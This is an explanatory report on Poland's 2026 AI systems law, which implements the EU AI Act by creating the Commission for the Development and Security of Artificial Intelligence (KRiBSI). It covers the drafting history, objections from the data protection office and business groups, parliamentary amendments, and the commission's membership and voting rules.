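# Poland's AI systems law and the Commission for AI Development and Security

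## What EU law required and why Poland chose a new regulator

Poland enforces the European Union's AI Act through its Act of 3 July 2026 on artificial intelligence systems (the 2026 Act). The 2026 Act creates a new regulator, the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI in Polish). President Karol Nawrocki signed the law on 24 July 2026, and most of it took effect on 11 August. The chapters on inspections, proceedings and fines had a later start date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Poland* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation.

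The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. It bans a few uses of AI and puts detailed duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It also requires disclosure in some other cases, such as when a person is talking to a machine. Poland could not relax these rules and did not need to repeat them, so Poland's 2026 Act has no chapter on what companies must do. EU law left national parliaments to decide which office checks compliance and what procedure it must follow to impose a fine.

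### Article 70 and the August 2025 deadline

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to set up or designate at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems comply with the Act and can order corrections, withdrawals and fines. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Each state must also name a market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's contact point, describes the role on its page *Single Point of Contact* as the central contact for the EU's AI Office and other states' authorities. Article 5 of Poland's 2026 AI systems law, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw), makes KRiBSI both the market surveillance authority and the contact point.

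*Article 70*, the European Commission's online edition of the provision, gives the current wording, which allows each state to have one authority or several, according to its "organisational needs". These authorities, including notifying authorities, must act "independently, impartially and without bias". They must have adequate money, technology and infrastructure, and enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, as well as knowledge of the relevant standards and laws. The article does not specify how many staff are enough. States must review their needs every year and report to the European Commission on money and staff every two years.

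The first of those reports was due on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for states to name their authorities. On its page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the European Commission reserved the right to open an infringement procedure against any state without a market surveillance authority by then. Poland missed the deadline by a year and nine days, counting to the day KRiBSI's legal basis took effect.

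### What the digital omnibus postponed

The deadline for authorities fell in the middle of a staggered timetable. The EU then changed that timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, the day Poland published the 2026 Act. The European Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties apply once technical standards were available, or by a set final date at the latest. The final text sets fixed dates instead.

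| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New bans on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| National authorities; fines for prohibited practices | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
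| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing programme) in each state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems defined by their use, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus therefore gave Poland sixteen more months before the first of the heaviest duties apply. Its preamble cites missing standards and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities", so the postponement was partly the result of states being late. The omnibus kept the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities and changed only one paragraph of Article 70, on guidance to smaller firms. It also left the original bans unchanged, and these had been in force for eighteen months before Poland had a law naming anyone to enforce them.

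The omnibus also changed how supervision is divided between the European Commission and national regulators. The Commission's AI Office already supervised general-purpose models, the large models underneath chatbots. It is now also solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore usually supervises a chatbot made by the developer of the underlying model, while an unrelated Polish firm that uses the chatbot remains under national supervision. If KRiBSI suspects the developer of a breach, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has four months to announce whether it will act.

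### The Ministry's case for a new body

Under Article 70 of the AI Act, Poland could give the whole task to an existing regulator, divide it among several, or create a new body. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which wrote the Polish law, asked the public about this choice in an open pre-consultation from 2 to 23 April 2024, before the AI Act entered into force.

Fifty organisations took part. The vast majority wanted a new market surveillance authority, according to Poland Insight's *The Future of AI in Poland* (2024). They argued that existing institutions lacked the skills and resources, that a specialised agency would benefit both business and the state, and that a new body would avoid disputes over jurisdiction among the existing ones. The minority variously proposed UOKiK (competition and consumers), UODO (personal data), KNF (finance), KRRiT (broadcasting), UKE (telecoms) and the digital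 affairs minister.

Respondents split on the notifying authority, with 25 favouring a new institution and 19 an existing one, most often the Polish Centre for Accreditation. Twenty-three wanted a single institution to do both jobs. The government eventually kept the jobs separate and made the digital affairs minister the notifying authority. The respondents chose to take part and had no bill to review in April 2024, so the results show little more than a leaning among interested organisations.

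The Ministry gave its reasons in the explanatory memorandum (*Uzasadnienie*) to the bill, starting from the staffing rule in Article 70 of the AI Act. It found that no Polish institution combined the legal status, role and qualified staff that the Act requires, and that UOKiK, UKE and UODO had each recently taken on major new duties under other EU laws. It argued that specialists were scarce and that several authorities with parallel tasks would compete for them. Splitting the work would also cost more, since each authority would need expertise in every field the Act lists. The Ministry cited Spain as a country that had already legislated for a specialised AI institution. It also ruled out its own minister, arguing that a market surveillance authority must be independent of the government administration.

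Scarcity and cost are good arguments against dividing the task, but they count for little against giving all of it to one existing regulator, which could hire the same specialists and would already have offices, lawyers and a payroll. The Ministry's other two objections to that option were that the candidates were busy and that none was qualified, but a new body also starts with no qualified staff. The Ministry of Finance challenged this part of the argument. According to *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Berlin research institute interface, it first recommended a unit inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs and later proposed placing the new commission within UKE, which it considered cheaper. The brief is the fullest comparison of Poland's model with those of other states.

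Spain is also an awkward precedent for a single new regulator. It created a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023, but interface counts seven Spanish market surveillance bodies, including the data protection agency and the central bank.

The argument from independence goes further than the wording of Article 70, which does not expressly exclude a ministry. Member states may appoint any kind of public entity, according to *The AI Act*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide to their responsibilities. The Ministry's stricter reading is defensible because public offices also use AI, so a minister would be supervising colleagues. But Article 70 holds notifying authorities to the same standard of independence, and Poland gave that role to the minister.

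### Poland beside the other member states

Most EU governments that had chosen or proposed a model by early 2026 divided market surveillance among more than one body. Using data from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, interface found that nine of the 27 member states had officially designated their authorities, ten had proposals pending and eight had announced nothing. Of the 19 states with a known model, 17 divided the task. The number of bodies was two each in Germany and Hungary, 11 in Sweden, 13 each in Ireland and Latvia, and 14 in France. Only Lithuania and Poland chose a single body. Lithuania used its existing communications regulator, so Poland was the only one of the 19 to give the whole task to a new institution. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026), written for the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, reports the same figures, but it is a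 short version of the interface brief and not a separate count.

Other tallies also show slow progress. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that the European Commission's public list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. In mid-June, the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu listed only nine states with both authorities in place, 12 partway there and six with none.

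Speed is the obvious argument for using existing regulators, but the evidence for it is mixed. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland's government had designated some 15 authorities by the middle of September 2025, about six weeks after the deadline and eleven months before the 2026 Act took effect. But at least eight of the ten states whose proposals were still pending in early 2026 had also chosen to divide the task, and they had not finished any sooner than Poland.

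Sector knowledge is a more important consideration, because high-risk AI is used in hospitals, banks, schools and police stations. A financial supervisor already understands how a bank scores borrowers, while a single new authority has to learn about every sector from the beginning. The closest parallel interface offers is Norway, which once assigned the same examiners to banks and insurers and lost more in specialist expertise than it gained in consistency. To address this problem, Poland let its regulators for consumer protection (UOKiK), finance (KNF), broadcasting (KRRiT) and telecoms (UKE) each name one member of KRiBSI. Health, education and policing have no reserved seats, although a wrong decision by an AI system in those fields can seriously harm a person.

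The main arguments for a single regulator are that companies have one office to ask and the AI Act is interpreted the same way in every sector. It also helps Brussels, because each state has one representative on the European AI Board, where national authorities coordinate, and a country with 13 regulators may have to agree a position at home first. Concentrating specialists in one body also makes sense where the public sector cannot match private salaries, as Abrams and Taylor argued about financial supervision in a 2000 paper for the International Monetary Fund. Ireland's experience offers some evidence that even a state with many regulators may need a central body. It planned a new National AI Office, with no market surveillance powers of its own, to coordinate its regulators, supply technical expertise and deal with Brussels.

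KRiBSI is Poland's only market surveillance authority for now, but others may join it by the time the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027, which would bring Poland closer to the other countries. In the memorandum, the Ministry described the bill as incomplete because it did not settle the supervision of high-risk systems. Authorities for fields such as medicine, transport, public security and border protection were to be added later. The Ministry had held that part back while it waited for European Commission guidelines and then for the omnibus. The comparison with France's 14 bodies is therefore between a full national plan and the first part of one.

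An established regulator's clearest advantage is its independence. It has its own office, its own staff and a record of decisions that courts have tested. EU data protection law also guarantees the independence of UODO, which objected to the drafts of Poland's AI law. KRiBSI has to build such a record from nothing, with staff from the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The memorandum had ruled out the head of that ministry as the regulator because the minister was not independent enough.

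## Drafts, consultation and the missed deadline, 2024 to early 2026

The Ministry of Digital Affairs opened its first draft for public consultation on 16 October 2024, nine and a half months before the EU deadline. The consultation closed on 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems entered into force with grace period*. The Ministry published a revised version on 11 February 2025 and prepared two more, in September and November. Government lawyers reviewed the text on 2 March 2026, and the Council of Ministers adopted the bill on 31 March. Digital Policy Alert and UODO's president, Mirosław Wróblewski, both give that date, a Tuesday, and TVP Info also reported that ministers adopted the bill on a Tuesday.

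### How KRiBSI changed from draft to draft

| | October 2024 draft | February 2025 draft | Government bill, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members besides the chair and deputies | Unpaid representatives of public bodies, including UODO and the Commissioner for Human Rights | UODO and the Commissioner removed; the medicines office and the Children's Ombudsman on the list | Four, named by UOKiK, KNF, KRRiT and UKE |
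| Choice of chair | Prime minister, from a committee's shortlist | Sejm with the Senate's consent, for five years | Sejm with the Senate's consent, two terms at most |
| Staff | KRiBSI's own office | KRiBSI's own office, outside the civil service | A unit inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Guidance | General and individual interpretations | Individual opinions and general explanations | Binding individual opinions and non-binding explanations |

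The prime minister's role in the first draft had a practical flaw as well as a political one. *Opinia Krajowej Izby Gospodarczej do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, the Polish Chamber of Commerce's response of 14 November 2024, pointed out that the committee could put forward a single candidate. That would have left the prime minister no real choice, and the draft did not settle whether he could refuse. The chamber wanted a shortlist of two or three candidates, with written reasons.

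The February draft gave parliament the decision on who would chair KRiBSI, and the Ministry presented this as the guarantee of the body's independence. The draft also dropped the requirement of an open competition for the chair, though it kept one for the deputies. PIIT's *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2025), a position paper from Poland's chamber of information technology and telecommunications, asked for the competition to be restored. The government did not restore it, and in its memorandum to the Sejm it compared the new procedure to the election of the Commissioner for Human Rights and the head of the state audit office. The change made it harder for a government to pick the chair alone, but a parliamentary majority could still choose a candidate without an open competition.

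The Ministry of Digital Affairs announced the cut to four delegated members in *Tabela uwag do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)*, its replies to comments on the February draft. It gave no reason beyond a "renewed analysis" of the membership. The medicines office, which had asked in the consultation for the power to supervise AI in medical devices, lost its seat. The ombudsman for small and medium-sized enterprises asked for a seat but instead got the right to nominate candidates for the Social Council, KRiBSI's unpaid advisory body.

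The staffing plans changed later and more sharply. In its replies, written after 9 May 2025, the Ministry still defended a separate office outside the civil service. The head of the civil service had objected that people who prepare official decisions should be hired through open recruitment and follow civil service ethics, partly to protect the independence that Article 70 of the AI Act requires. The Ministry answered that AI specialists were scarce and that the office had to hire much as private companies do.

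By March 2026 the plan for a separate office had been dropped. Under the adopted bill, a new unit of the Ministry would serve KRiBSI, with staff on civil service terms, ordinary employment contracts or civil-law contracts. This partly met the civil service head's objection, but it tied the regulator more closely to a ministry. It was also close to what the Ministry of Finance had first recommended. The memorandum to the Sejm listed some safeguards: the unit's staff would answer to KRiBSI's chair, and KRiBSI could not delegate decisions on breaches to them. The chair would also report each year to the Sejm, rather than to the prime minister as the Ministry's 2025 replies had described.

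KRiBSI's powers changed less than its structure, but after the first consultation the Ministry cut back inspectors' powers, made remote inspection the default and added a chapter on regulatory sandboxes. It also replaced individual interpretations with individual opinions. An applicant who received no answer in time could treat its own reading of the law as confirmed.

### Why Poland missed the deadline

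The bill stayed with the government for more than sixteen months after the first consultation closed, then spent less than three months in parliament. The Council of Ministers adopted it almost eight months after the EU deadline of 2 August 2025.

The Ministry told commenters that it was dealing first with the provisions needed by August 2025 and would return to high-risk systems before August 2026. That plan and the later wait for EU guidelines and the omnibus explain what the bill left out. They do little to explain why the rest was late, since a shorter bill without the most complicated subject should have been quicker to finish.

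A disagreement over the new body is a more likely cause. According to the medicines office's comments in the Ministry's table, the Prime Minister's Chancellery had rejected the Ministry's claim that no existing institution had the right legal status. It noted that the presidents of UODO, UOKiK and UKE held similar positions, and asked for evidence that a new institution would be more efficient than one of them. The Ministry of Finance had doubts about the cost. These objections concerned the body's membership and staffing, the parts of the text that changed most. The evidence is circumstantial, but a disagreement fits the timetable better than the wait for Brussels does.

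Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza had argued that Poland did not need to hurry, because the AI Act applied directly and the EU's AI Office would coordinate its introduction. The Act did impose duties on companies directly but, as the government told the Sejm, only a statute could create the supervisory powers, complaints procedure and system of fines needed to enforce them.

From August 2025, therefore, a person who believed that a company was using a banned system had no Polish market surveillance authority to complain to. A firm unsure whether its product was legal could not get a binding opinion, and its competitors could break the bans without risking a fine from a Polish AI regulator. UODO could still act against AI operators, but only under data protection law and only where personal data was involved. Wróblewski noted in 2024 that it was already doing so under the General Data Protection Regulation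 (GDPR), for example over what operators told users about training on their conversations with services such as ChatGPT.

### UODO's objections and Article 74(8)

UODO pressed the Ministry harder than any other public body did. It sent a long opinion on the October draft, another on the February draft and a third to the Sejm in April 2026, after the government had adopted the bill.

UODO's first objection was to the October draft's plan to make its representative a member of KRiBSI, with a duty to support the chair. Wróblewski replied that EU law forbids a data protection authority to take part in another body's decisions except as an adviser or observer. He relied on two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. In a case against Austria, the court held that such authorities must be free of direct and indirect outside influence. In a case against Hungary, it added that even the possibility of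 influence over their decisions can be enough to compromise their independence.

The Ministry removed the seat. UODO then asked for a guaranteed place as a permanent observer, with access to case files and the right to submit a reasoned opinion that KRiBSI would have to consider. It got the place but not the other rights. The adopted bill let bodies that protect fundamental rights attend KRiBSI's meetings without a vote, and the Ministry had added UODO to its official list of such bodies on 9 May 2025. In his April letter, Wróblewski called the arrangement satisfactory but still wanted the law to include the right to submit an opinion.

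The larger dispute concerned Article 74(8) of the AI Act, which limits a state's choice of supervisor for the most sensitive high-risk systems. It covers AI used in:

- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- the courts and democratic processes;
- biometrics, such as face recognition, when used for any of these purposes.

For these systems, a state must name as market surveillance authority either its data protection authority or another authority that meets the conditions on independence and appointment in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. The purpose is to prevent an office that answers to the same government as the police from supervising police AI.

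Both early drafts gave KRiBSI only a duty to cooperate with UODO on such systems. Wróblewski argued that this failed to implement Article 74(8), because the article requires a formal designation and limits which bodies Poland can choose. His first opinion quoted both of the article's options. In his comments on the February draft and his letter of April 2026, he quoted only the first and described the task as UODO's exclusive competence. That goes further than the article, which allows Poland to appoint another body if it has the same guarantees.

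However, KRiBSI would have trouble qualifying, because Article 42 of the directive requires a supervisory authority to choose and have its own staff, and under the adopted bill KRiBSI's staff would work in a ministry. UODO was the obvious candidate, though not the only lawful one.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, supported UODO's position in its Statement 3/2024 of July 2024. According to Wróblewski's summary, the Board recommended that states designate data protection authorities for all systems covered by Article 74(8) and consider them for other high-risk systems that affect people's rights over their data. The Board's members would gain powers if states followed this advice, so it is not neutral, but for the Article 74(8) systems it recommends the first of the two options in the law.

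The Ministry answered that a later bill would deal with high-risk systems. UODO complained that it could not plan staff or money without a date or an outline for that bill. The government then deleted the clause on cooperation over these systems. Wróblewski welcomed the deletion because he considered the work UODO's alone, but the bill did not assign it to UODO and left the designation to another law.

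UODO also warned that two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same facts. A system that ranks job applicants, for instance, can break both the AI Act's rules on training data and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and the person affected could complain to both offices. An appeal against KRiBSI would go to the competition and consumer protection court in Warsaw, and an appeal against UODO to an administrative court. Wróblewski cited the EU court's 2023 judgment on Meta and the German competition authority. That judgment requires other regulators to respect the data protection authority's role. He asked for rules on transferring cases and settling disputes over jurisdiction.

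The Ministry replied in its table that KRiBSI would apply the AI Act and UODO the GDPR, so data protection cases would never reach the competition court. This did not address UODO's concern, because one set of facts can still produce two cases when different offices apply the two laws. The Ministry also thought it premature to create a mechanism for settling jurisdiction, since nobody could yet predict what disputes would arise. That uncertainty is a fair reason to keep the rules short, though a weak reason to have none.

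The adopted bill added one sentence to the data protection act, obliging UODO's president to cooperate with KRiBSI. Wróblewski called it a blank provision.

UODO had more success on personal data. The first draft would have let KRiBSI disregard several GDPR rights, including people's rights to see and correct their data, whenever these rights prevented it from doing its job. The February draft no longer let it disregard those two. UODO had also questioned an unexplained five-year limit on keeping data, and the bill replaced it with ten years from the end of a case. Wróblewski thanked the government for clarifying the period.

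### Complaints and fundamental rights

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the market surveillance authority. Under the February draft, the complainant would learn that KRiBSI had received the complaint, opened a case and closed it. The complainant would not be a party to the case, so could not read the file or appeal.

In March 2025 the Commissioner for Human Rights objected that this procedure treated a person who had been harmed like a whistleblower passing on a tip, and left that person worse off than someone making an ordinary complaint about a public office (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2025). The Commissioner asked the Ministry to decide what a finding against a company would mean for the complainant, including in a later claim for compensation. The Ministry had already given complainants more rights after the first consultation, but only further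 rights to information.

The Ministry's version probably satisfied the letter of EU law, because Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account but does not require a ruling on each one. The Commissioner argued that Poland was free to offer more and had chosen the minimum. In the same opinion, the Commissioner criticised the remaining limits on GDPR rights, because KRiBSI itself would decide when those rights interfered with its work.

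The trade union NSZZ asked that employers tell staff which AI system they use, how it works and how it affects pay and evaluation. It also asked that unions get access to the details and a say in impact assessments. The Ministry postponed the high-risk questions to the later bill and said that access to algorithms belonged in labour law.

The draft exempted all the statutory work of the intelligence and security services. The business group PIIT considered this a breach of EU law, because the AI Act's exemption is for national security and some of these services also investigate ordinary crime. The government kept the services outside KRiBSI's jurisdiction. It told the Sejm that the prime minister, or the minister who coordinates the services, would check their compliance with the AI Act. If a service used AI for ordinary policing, a minister would be a poor substitute for the independent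 authority that Article 74(8) requires.

### Business objections

Business groups mostly accepted that Poland needed a regulator but disagreed about its design. PIIT thought the mix of full-time leaders and delegated members unworkable. It argued that the delegates would earn nothing extra, remain loyal to their home institutions and have little time to follow the technology. It predicted that they would at best advise the chair and deputies, and that responsibility would become blurred. It proposed a professional body of full-time members, some of them nominated by business, universities and civil society. The Ministry reduced the number of delegates but kept the model.

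Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza rejected the first draft outright. It saw KRiBSI as a copy of KNF, which Poland had created in 2006 by merging three experienced financial supervisors in a market that already had detailed rules. AI had no such supervisors and no settled market. The chamber wanted KRiBSI to start by training specialists and bringing companies, researchers and officials together, and to take up supervision later. The comparison with KNF was a good one, but Poland could not postpone supervision because EU law required a working supervisor by August 2025.

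The Ministry conceded more on inspections. The ombudsman for small and medium-sized enterprises complained that the draft weakened the limits on inspections in Poland's general business law. IAB Polska, an internet industry association, feared that inspectors could read customers' files stored in the cloud. In its replies, the Ministry cited the narrower powers and said that inspectors would visit premises only when necessary. It also said that a revised article partly met IAB Polska's concerns. The employers' union ZPP, which supported the law's aims, asked for clearer procedures, protection of trade secrets and safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Ministry recorded ZPP's request as partly accepted.

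PIIT wanted cases to follow the familiar Code of Administrative Procedure as far as possible, because each new EU law was bringing Poland another set of deadlines and appeals. The adopted bill instead amended the Code of Civil Procedure to add a separate division on KRiBSI appeals.

Companies also worried that the bill would overlap with the EU's role. Konfederacja Lewiatan, a large employers' confederation, asked the Ministry in its *Uwagi do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2025) to delete or clarify a reference to general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Office supervises. Pracodawcy RP, another employers' group, made a similar point. The Ministry told Pracodawcy RP that it did not intend to add national duties to those in the AI Act, but general-purpose models stayed within the bill's scope.

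Critics complained that the law did little for AI development, even though the word "development" appears in KRiBSI's name. Two organisations proposed changing the law's title to match its contents, but the Ministry kept the original. The Polish Information Processing Society (PTI, 2024) suggested naming the law after the new commission and its supervisory mechanisms. PIIT preferred "act on supervision of the artificial intelligence market" because it found only one provision in the February draft that mentioned support.

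The state enterprise agency, PARP, asked for money to help small firms certify their systems, tax relief for companies investing in lawful AI, and sandboxes that a firm could enter by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for a decision. The Ministry marked the sandbox request as accepted, citing the chapter it had added after the first consultation, but did not address entry by notification. It responded to the request for financial help by offering small and medium-sized firms free participation in the sandbox.

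## Parliament's changes and the body it created, April to July 2026

The Sejm sent the government bill (print 2443) to its digital affairs committee on 29 April 2026, and the Act is dated 3 July. In those nine weeks, parliament gave outsiders a role in recruiting KRiBSI's deputy chairs and set deadlines for the Senate to decide on appointing or dismissing a chair. It left the seven seats, the voting rule and the staffing by the Ministry of Digital Affairs as drafted.

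### Nine weeks in parliament

A standing subcommittee on AI and the transparency of algorithms went through the bill on 13 and 14 May and made a small change to its wording. The government's bill had called the four Commission members from other regulators "representatives" of those bodies. In the subcommittee's text, the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie podkomisji* (2026), the regulators name these members, but the members are no longer called representatives. This fits the clause on members' independence better, because a representative normally acts for whoever sent them.

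Most of the argument over KRiBSI's structure came later, in the full committee, at second reading and in the Senate.

| Proposal | Proposer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three-fifths majority in the Sejm to appoint the chair | Three opposition MPs | Not in the Act |
| Five-person panel to recruit deputies, with one nominee of the Commissioner for Human Rights and one of the chair | Three opposition MPs | Not in the Act |
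| The same panel, with two nominees of the chair and none of the Commissioner | The Left | Article 32 |
| One month for the Senate to decide on a new chair; silence means consent | The Left | Article 28 |
| A duty to choose an expert, independent and pluralistic Social Council | Konfederacja | Not in the Act |
| A duty to give the Social Council reasons for not following its opinion | Konfederacja | Not in the Act |
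| One month for the Senate to decide on dismissing a chair; silence means consent | Senate | Article 30 |
| A new timetable for appointing the first chair | Senate | Not in the Act |

The proposal to require a three-fifths majority to choose the chair, instead of the ordinary majority in the Act, would have changed the most. The Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026), the committee's report of 2 June, lists it as a minority motion by Piotr Uściński, Katarzyna Czochara and Dariusz Stefaniuk, all elected for the opposition party Law and Justice (PiS). With all 460 members voting, a chair would have needed 276 votes, which few Polish governments could supply alone. A governing majority would usually have had to find a candidate whom part of the opposition could accept. But the Sejm might have failed to agree on anyone, and Poland was already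 late.

The same three MPs wanted to change the panel that recruits deputies. Under the government bill, the chair would have appointed the whole panel of at least three people. The MPs proposed five members, one each from the chair, the Social Council, UODO, the Polish Academy of Sciences and the Commissioner for Human Rights. At second reading on 10 June, the Left (Lewica), the party of digital affairs minister Krzysztof Gawkowski, proposed an almost identical panel but gave the Commissioner's place to a second nominee of the chair. This version became law, so the chair now fills two of the five places and still appoints the panel's head.

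MPs tabled 19 amendments at second reading, six from the Left and 13 from Konfederacja, a right-wing opposition party. In its supplementary report, *Dodatkowe sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026), the Sejm committee recommended all six and none of the 13. Konfederacja mostly wanted a narrower law that was easier on companies. It proposed taking general-purpose models out of the law's scope, restricting inspectors' access to cloud data and emails, and letting KRiBSI reduce a fine by up to 90 per cent instead of 50.

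The medicines office had lost its seat on KRiBSI during the drafting, but one of the Left's amendments made it responsible for approving organisations that certify AI in medical devices. The digital affairs minister remains the notifying authority named in the Act, so the office has to pass information about its approvals to the minister.

Gawkowski defended the bill mainly as an economic measure. Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026) quoted him telling the Sejm that Poland should stop being a tenant who pays rent for foreign technology and become an architect of AI systems. The Sejm passed the bill on 11 June by 421 votes to 3, with 18 abstentions. Much of the opposition voted for it, although some opposition members had just tried to change the regulator's design.

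### The Senate's corrections

The Senate adopted 25 amendments on 25 June. Most tidied wording and cross-references, but a few affected KRiBSI's leaders. *Uchwała w sprawie ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the Senate resolution that sets out and explains the amendments, identified a conflict between rules on outside business interests. The Sejm's text had placed the chair and deputies under a general law on public officials, whose penalties, including termination of employment, clashed with the closed list of reasons for dismissing a KRiBSI chair. The Senate exempted them from the general ban and left only the AI law's own rules on conflicts of interest.

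It also found that one article required the chair to file a declaration of assets with the digital affairs minister, while another specified the prime minister. It deleted the first article. The chair now files with the prime minister, and the deputies file with the chair.

The Sejm's committee resisted only the last amendment, on appointing the first chair. The Sejm's text gave the two houses a total of two months from the day the law took effect to complete the appointment, and required KRiBSI to meet within three months of that day. The Senate called this a possible "procedural trap". If the Sejm took most of the two months, the Senate would have little or no time to consider the candidate, and if the appointment came late, nobody could call the first meeting on time. The Senate proposed giving each house one month and requiring the first meeting within a month of the Senate's consent.

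The committee accepted the first 24 amendments but recommended rejecting the Senate's change to the timetable. Its Sejm report, dated 2 July, contains no reasons. The Act therefore keeps the original timetable, under which the chair must be appointed by 11 October and the first meeting held by 11 November. The Senate had the better argument, since the later deadline depends on an appointment that may not have happened by then. President Nawrocki signed the Act on 24 July, three weeks after its adoption.

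### The seven members

Parliament kept the four seats for delegated members, and the recorded amendments include no challenge to them. The seats appear in the text that the lower house sent to the Senate, the Sejm's *Ustawa z dnia 11 czerwca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), and in the final Act in Dziennik Ustaw, the official journal. KRiBSI has a chair, two deputies and one member delegated by each of four regulators: UOKiK, KNF, KRRiT and UKE.

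The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and nobody may serve more than two terms. The chair and deputies must be Polish citizens with a master's degree or its equivalent, a significant record in AI and at least three years in management at information technology organisations. Neither legal training nor experience in fundamental rights is required, although Article 70 of the AI Act expects an authority's staff to understand both fields. KRiBSI will have to rely on its staff and the delegated members for that knowledge.

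Parliament can dismiss the chair before the end of a term only for one of these reasons:

- a final conviction for an intentional crime, including a tax crime;
- a ban on holding senior or especially responsible public posts;
- a breach of the rules on outside work and conflicts of interest;
- resignation;
- loss of Polish citizenship;
- an illness of more than three months that leaves the chair unable to work.

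The chair cannot be dismissed for poor results or disagreements with the government, which is the best legal protection anyone at KRiBSI has. A new majority in the Sejm has to wait for the chair's term to end, and even then the chair stays in office until a successor arrives.

The deputies have less job security than the chair, who appoints them for five years from a shortlist of up to three people drawn up by the panel after an open call. The Act lists no grounds for dismissing them. It treats their posts as employment by appointment under the Labour Code, which the person who made the appointment can normally end. A deputy who disagrees with the chair may therefore be at greater risk of dismissal than a chair who disagrees with parliament.

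The Act sets no term of office or qualifications for the delegated members and does not protect them from recall by the regulator that chose them. They receive travel and accommodation costs but no pay for this work. PIIT worried about their loyalty to their home institutions and predicted that they would be short of time. A single sentence in the Act addresses the loyalty concern by making all members independent in their KRiBSI duties, but the Act does nothing about the shortage of time.

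The conflict-of-interest rules are much stricter. The chair and deputies may not belong to a political party or trade union, and the only other job they may hold is an academic one. No member or employee may hold shares in an entity the Commission supervises. Read literally, this ban could cover most large listed companies, because the AI Act also binds businesses that only use AI.

### How KRiBSI votes

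Under Article 21, the Commission decides by simple majority in an open vote, with at least five members taking part. In a tie, the vote of the chair, or of a deputy the chair has chosen for the purpose, decides. These rules give the three full-time leaders more weight than their share of the seats, which is three of seven. The table covers the case where the three vote together, every delegated member present opposes them and nobody abstains.

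| Delegated members present | Votes for the leaders | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 | 2 | The leaders win |
| Three | 3 | 3 | The leaders win on the chair's casting vote |
| Four | 3 | 4 | The leaders lose |

If the chair and both deputies vote together, they can therefore lose only when all four delegated members attend and vote against them. If one of the four abstains, the vote is tied and the chair prevails. This follows from the text of the law and doesn't show that the three will vote together. They might, because the chair has a role in choosing the deputies, but the deputies may also disagree with the chair often.

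Any three delegated members can stop KRiBSI from deciding anything by staying away, because the four people left are too few for a quorum. The delegated members are therefore more than the advisers PIIT expected them to be, although they must all vote together to outvote the leaders.

The balance is different at the start. Until the deputies take office, KRiBSI has at most five members, the chair and four delegated by regulators, and all five must take part in every resolution. The delegated members have a clear majority, and any one of them can block any resolution by not taking part. The recruitment rules prolong this stage, because the panel that selects deputies needs a nominee of the Social Council, and only KRiBSI can appoint the Council. As the text stands, the panel can't be complete until the chair and all four delegated members have taken part in choosing a Council.

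### The Social Council

The Council has 9 to 15 members, whom KRiBSI chooses for two years. A wide range of bodies can propose candidates:

- local government;
- the ombudsmen for human rights, children, patients, and small and medium-sized businesses;
- the chief labour inspector;
- chambers of commerce, employers' associations and the main trade unions;
- universities and research institutes;
- foundations and associations working on AI, human rights, digital education and related subjects, or managing authors' copyrights.

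The Act reserves no Council seats for any of these groups, so the range of nominators does not guarantee a balanced Council. KRiBSI could lawfully fill every seat with candidates from business. Konfederacja's amendment would have required KRiBSI to consider the need for expertise, independence and a mix of views, including through academics and non-governmental organisations. This modest requirement would have given critics a legal standard to cite if the Council turned out one-sided.

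The Council gives opinions at KRiBSI's request or on its own initiative. KRiBSI must publish them but does not have to follow them or explain why it departs from them. Konfederacja's other proposal would have required a short explanation each time, while leaving KRiBSI just as free to decide. The Council can also pass on requests to open a case against a company.

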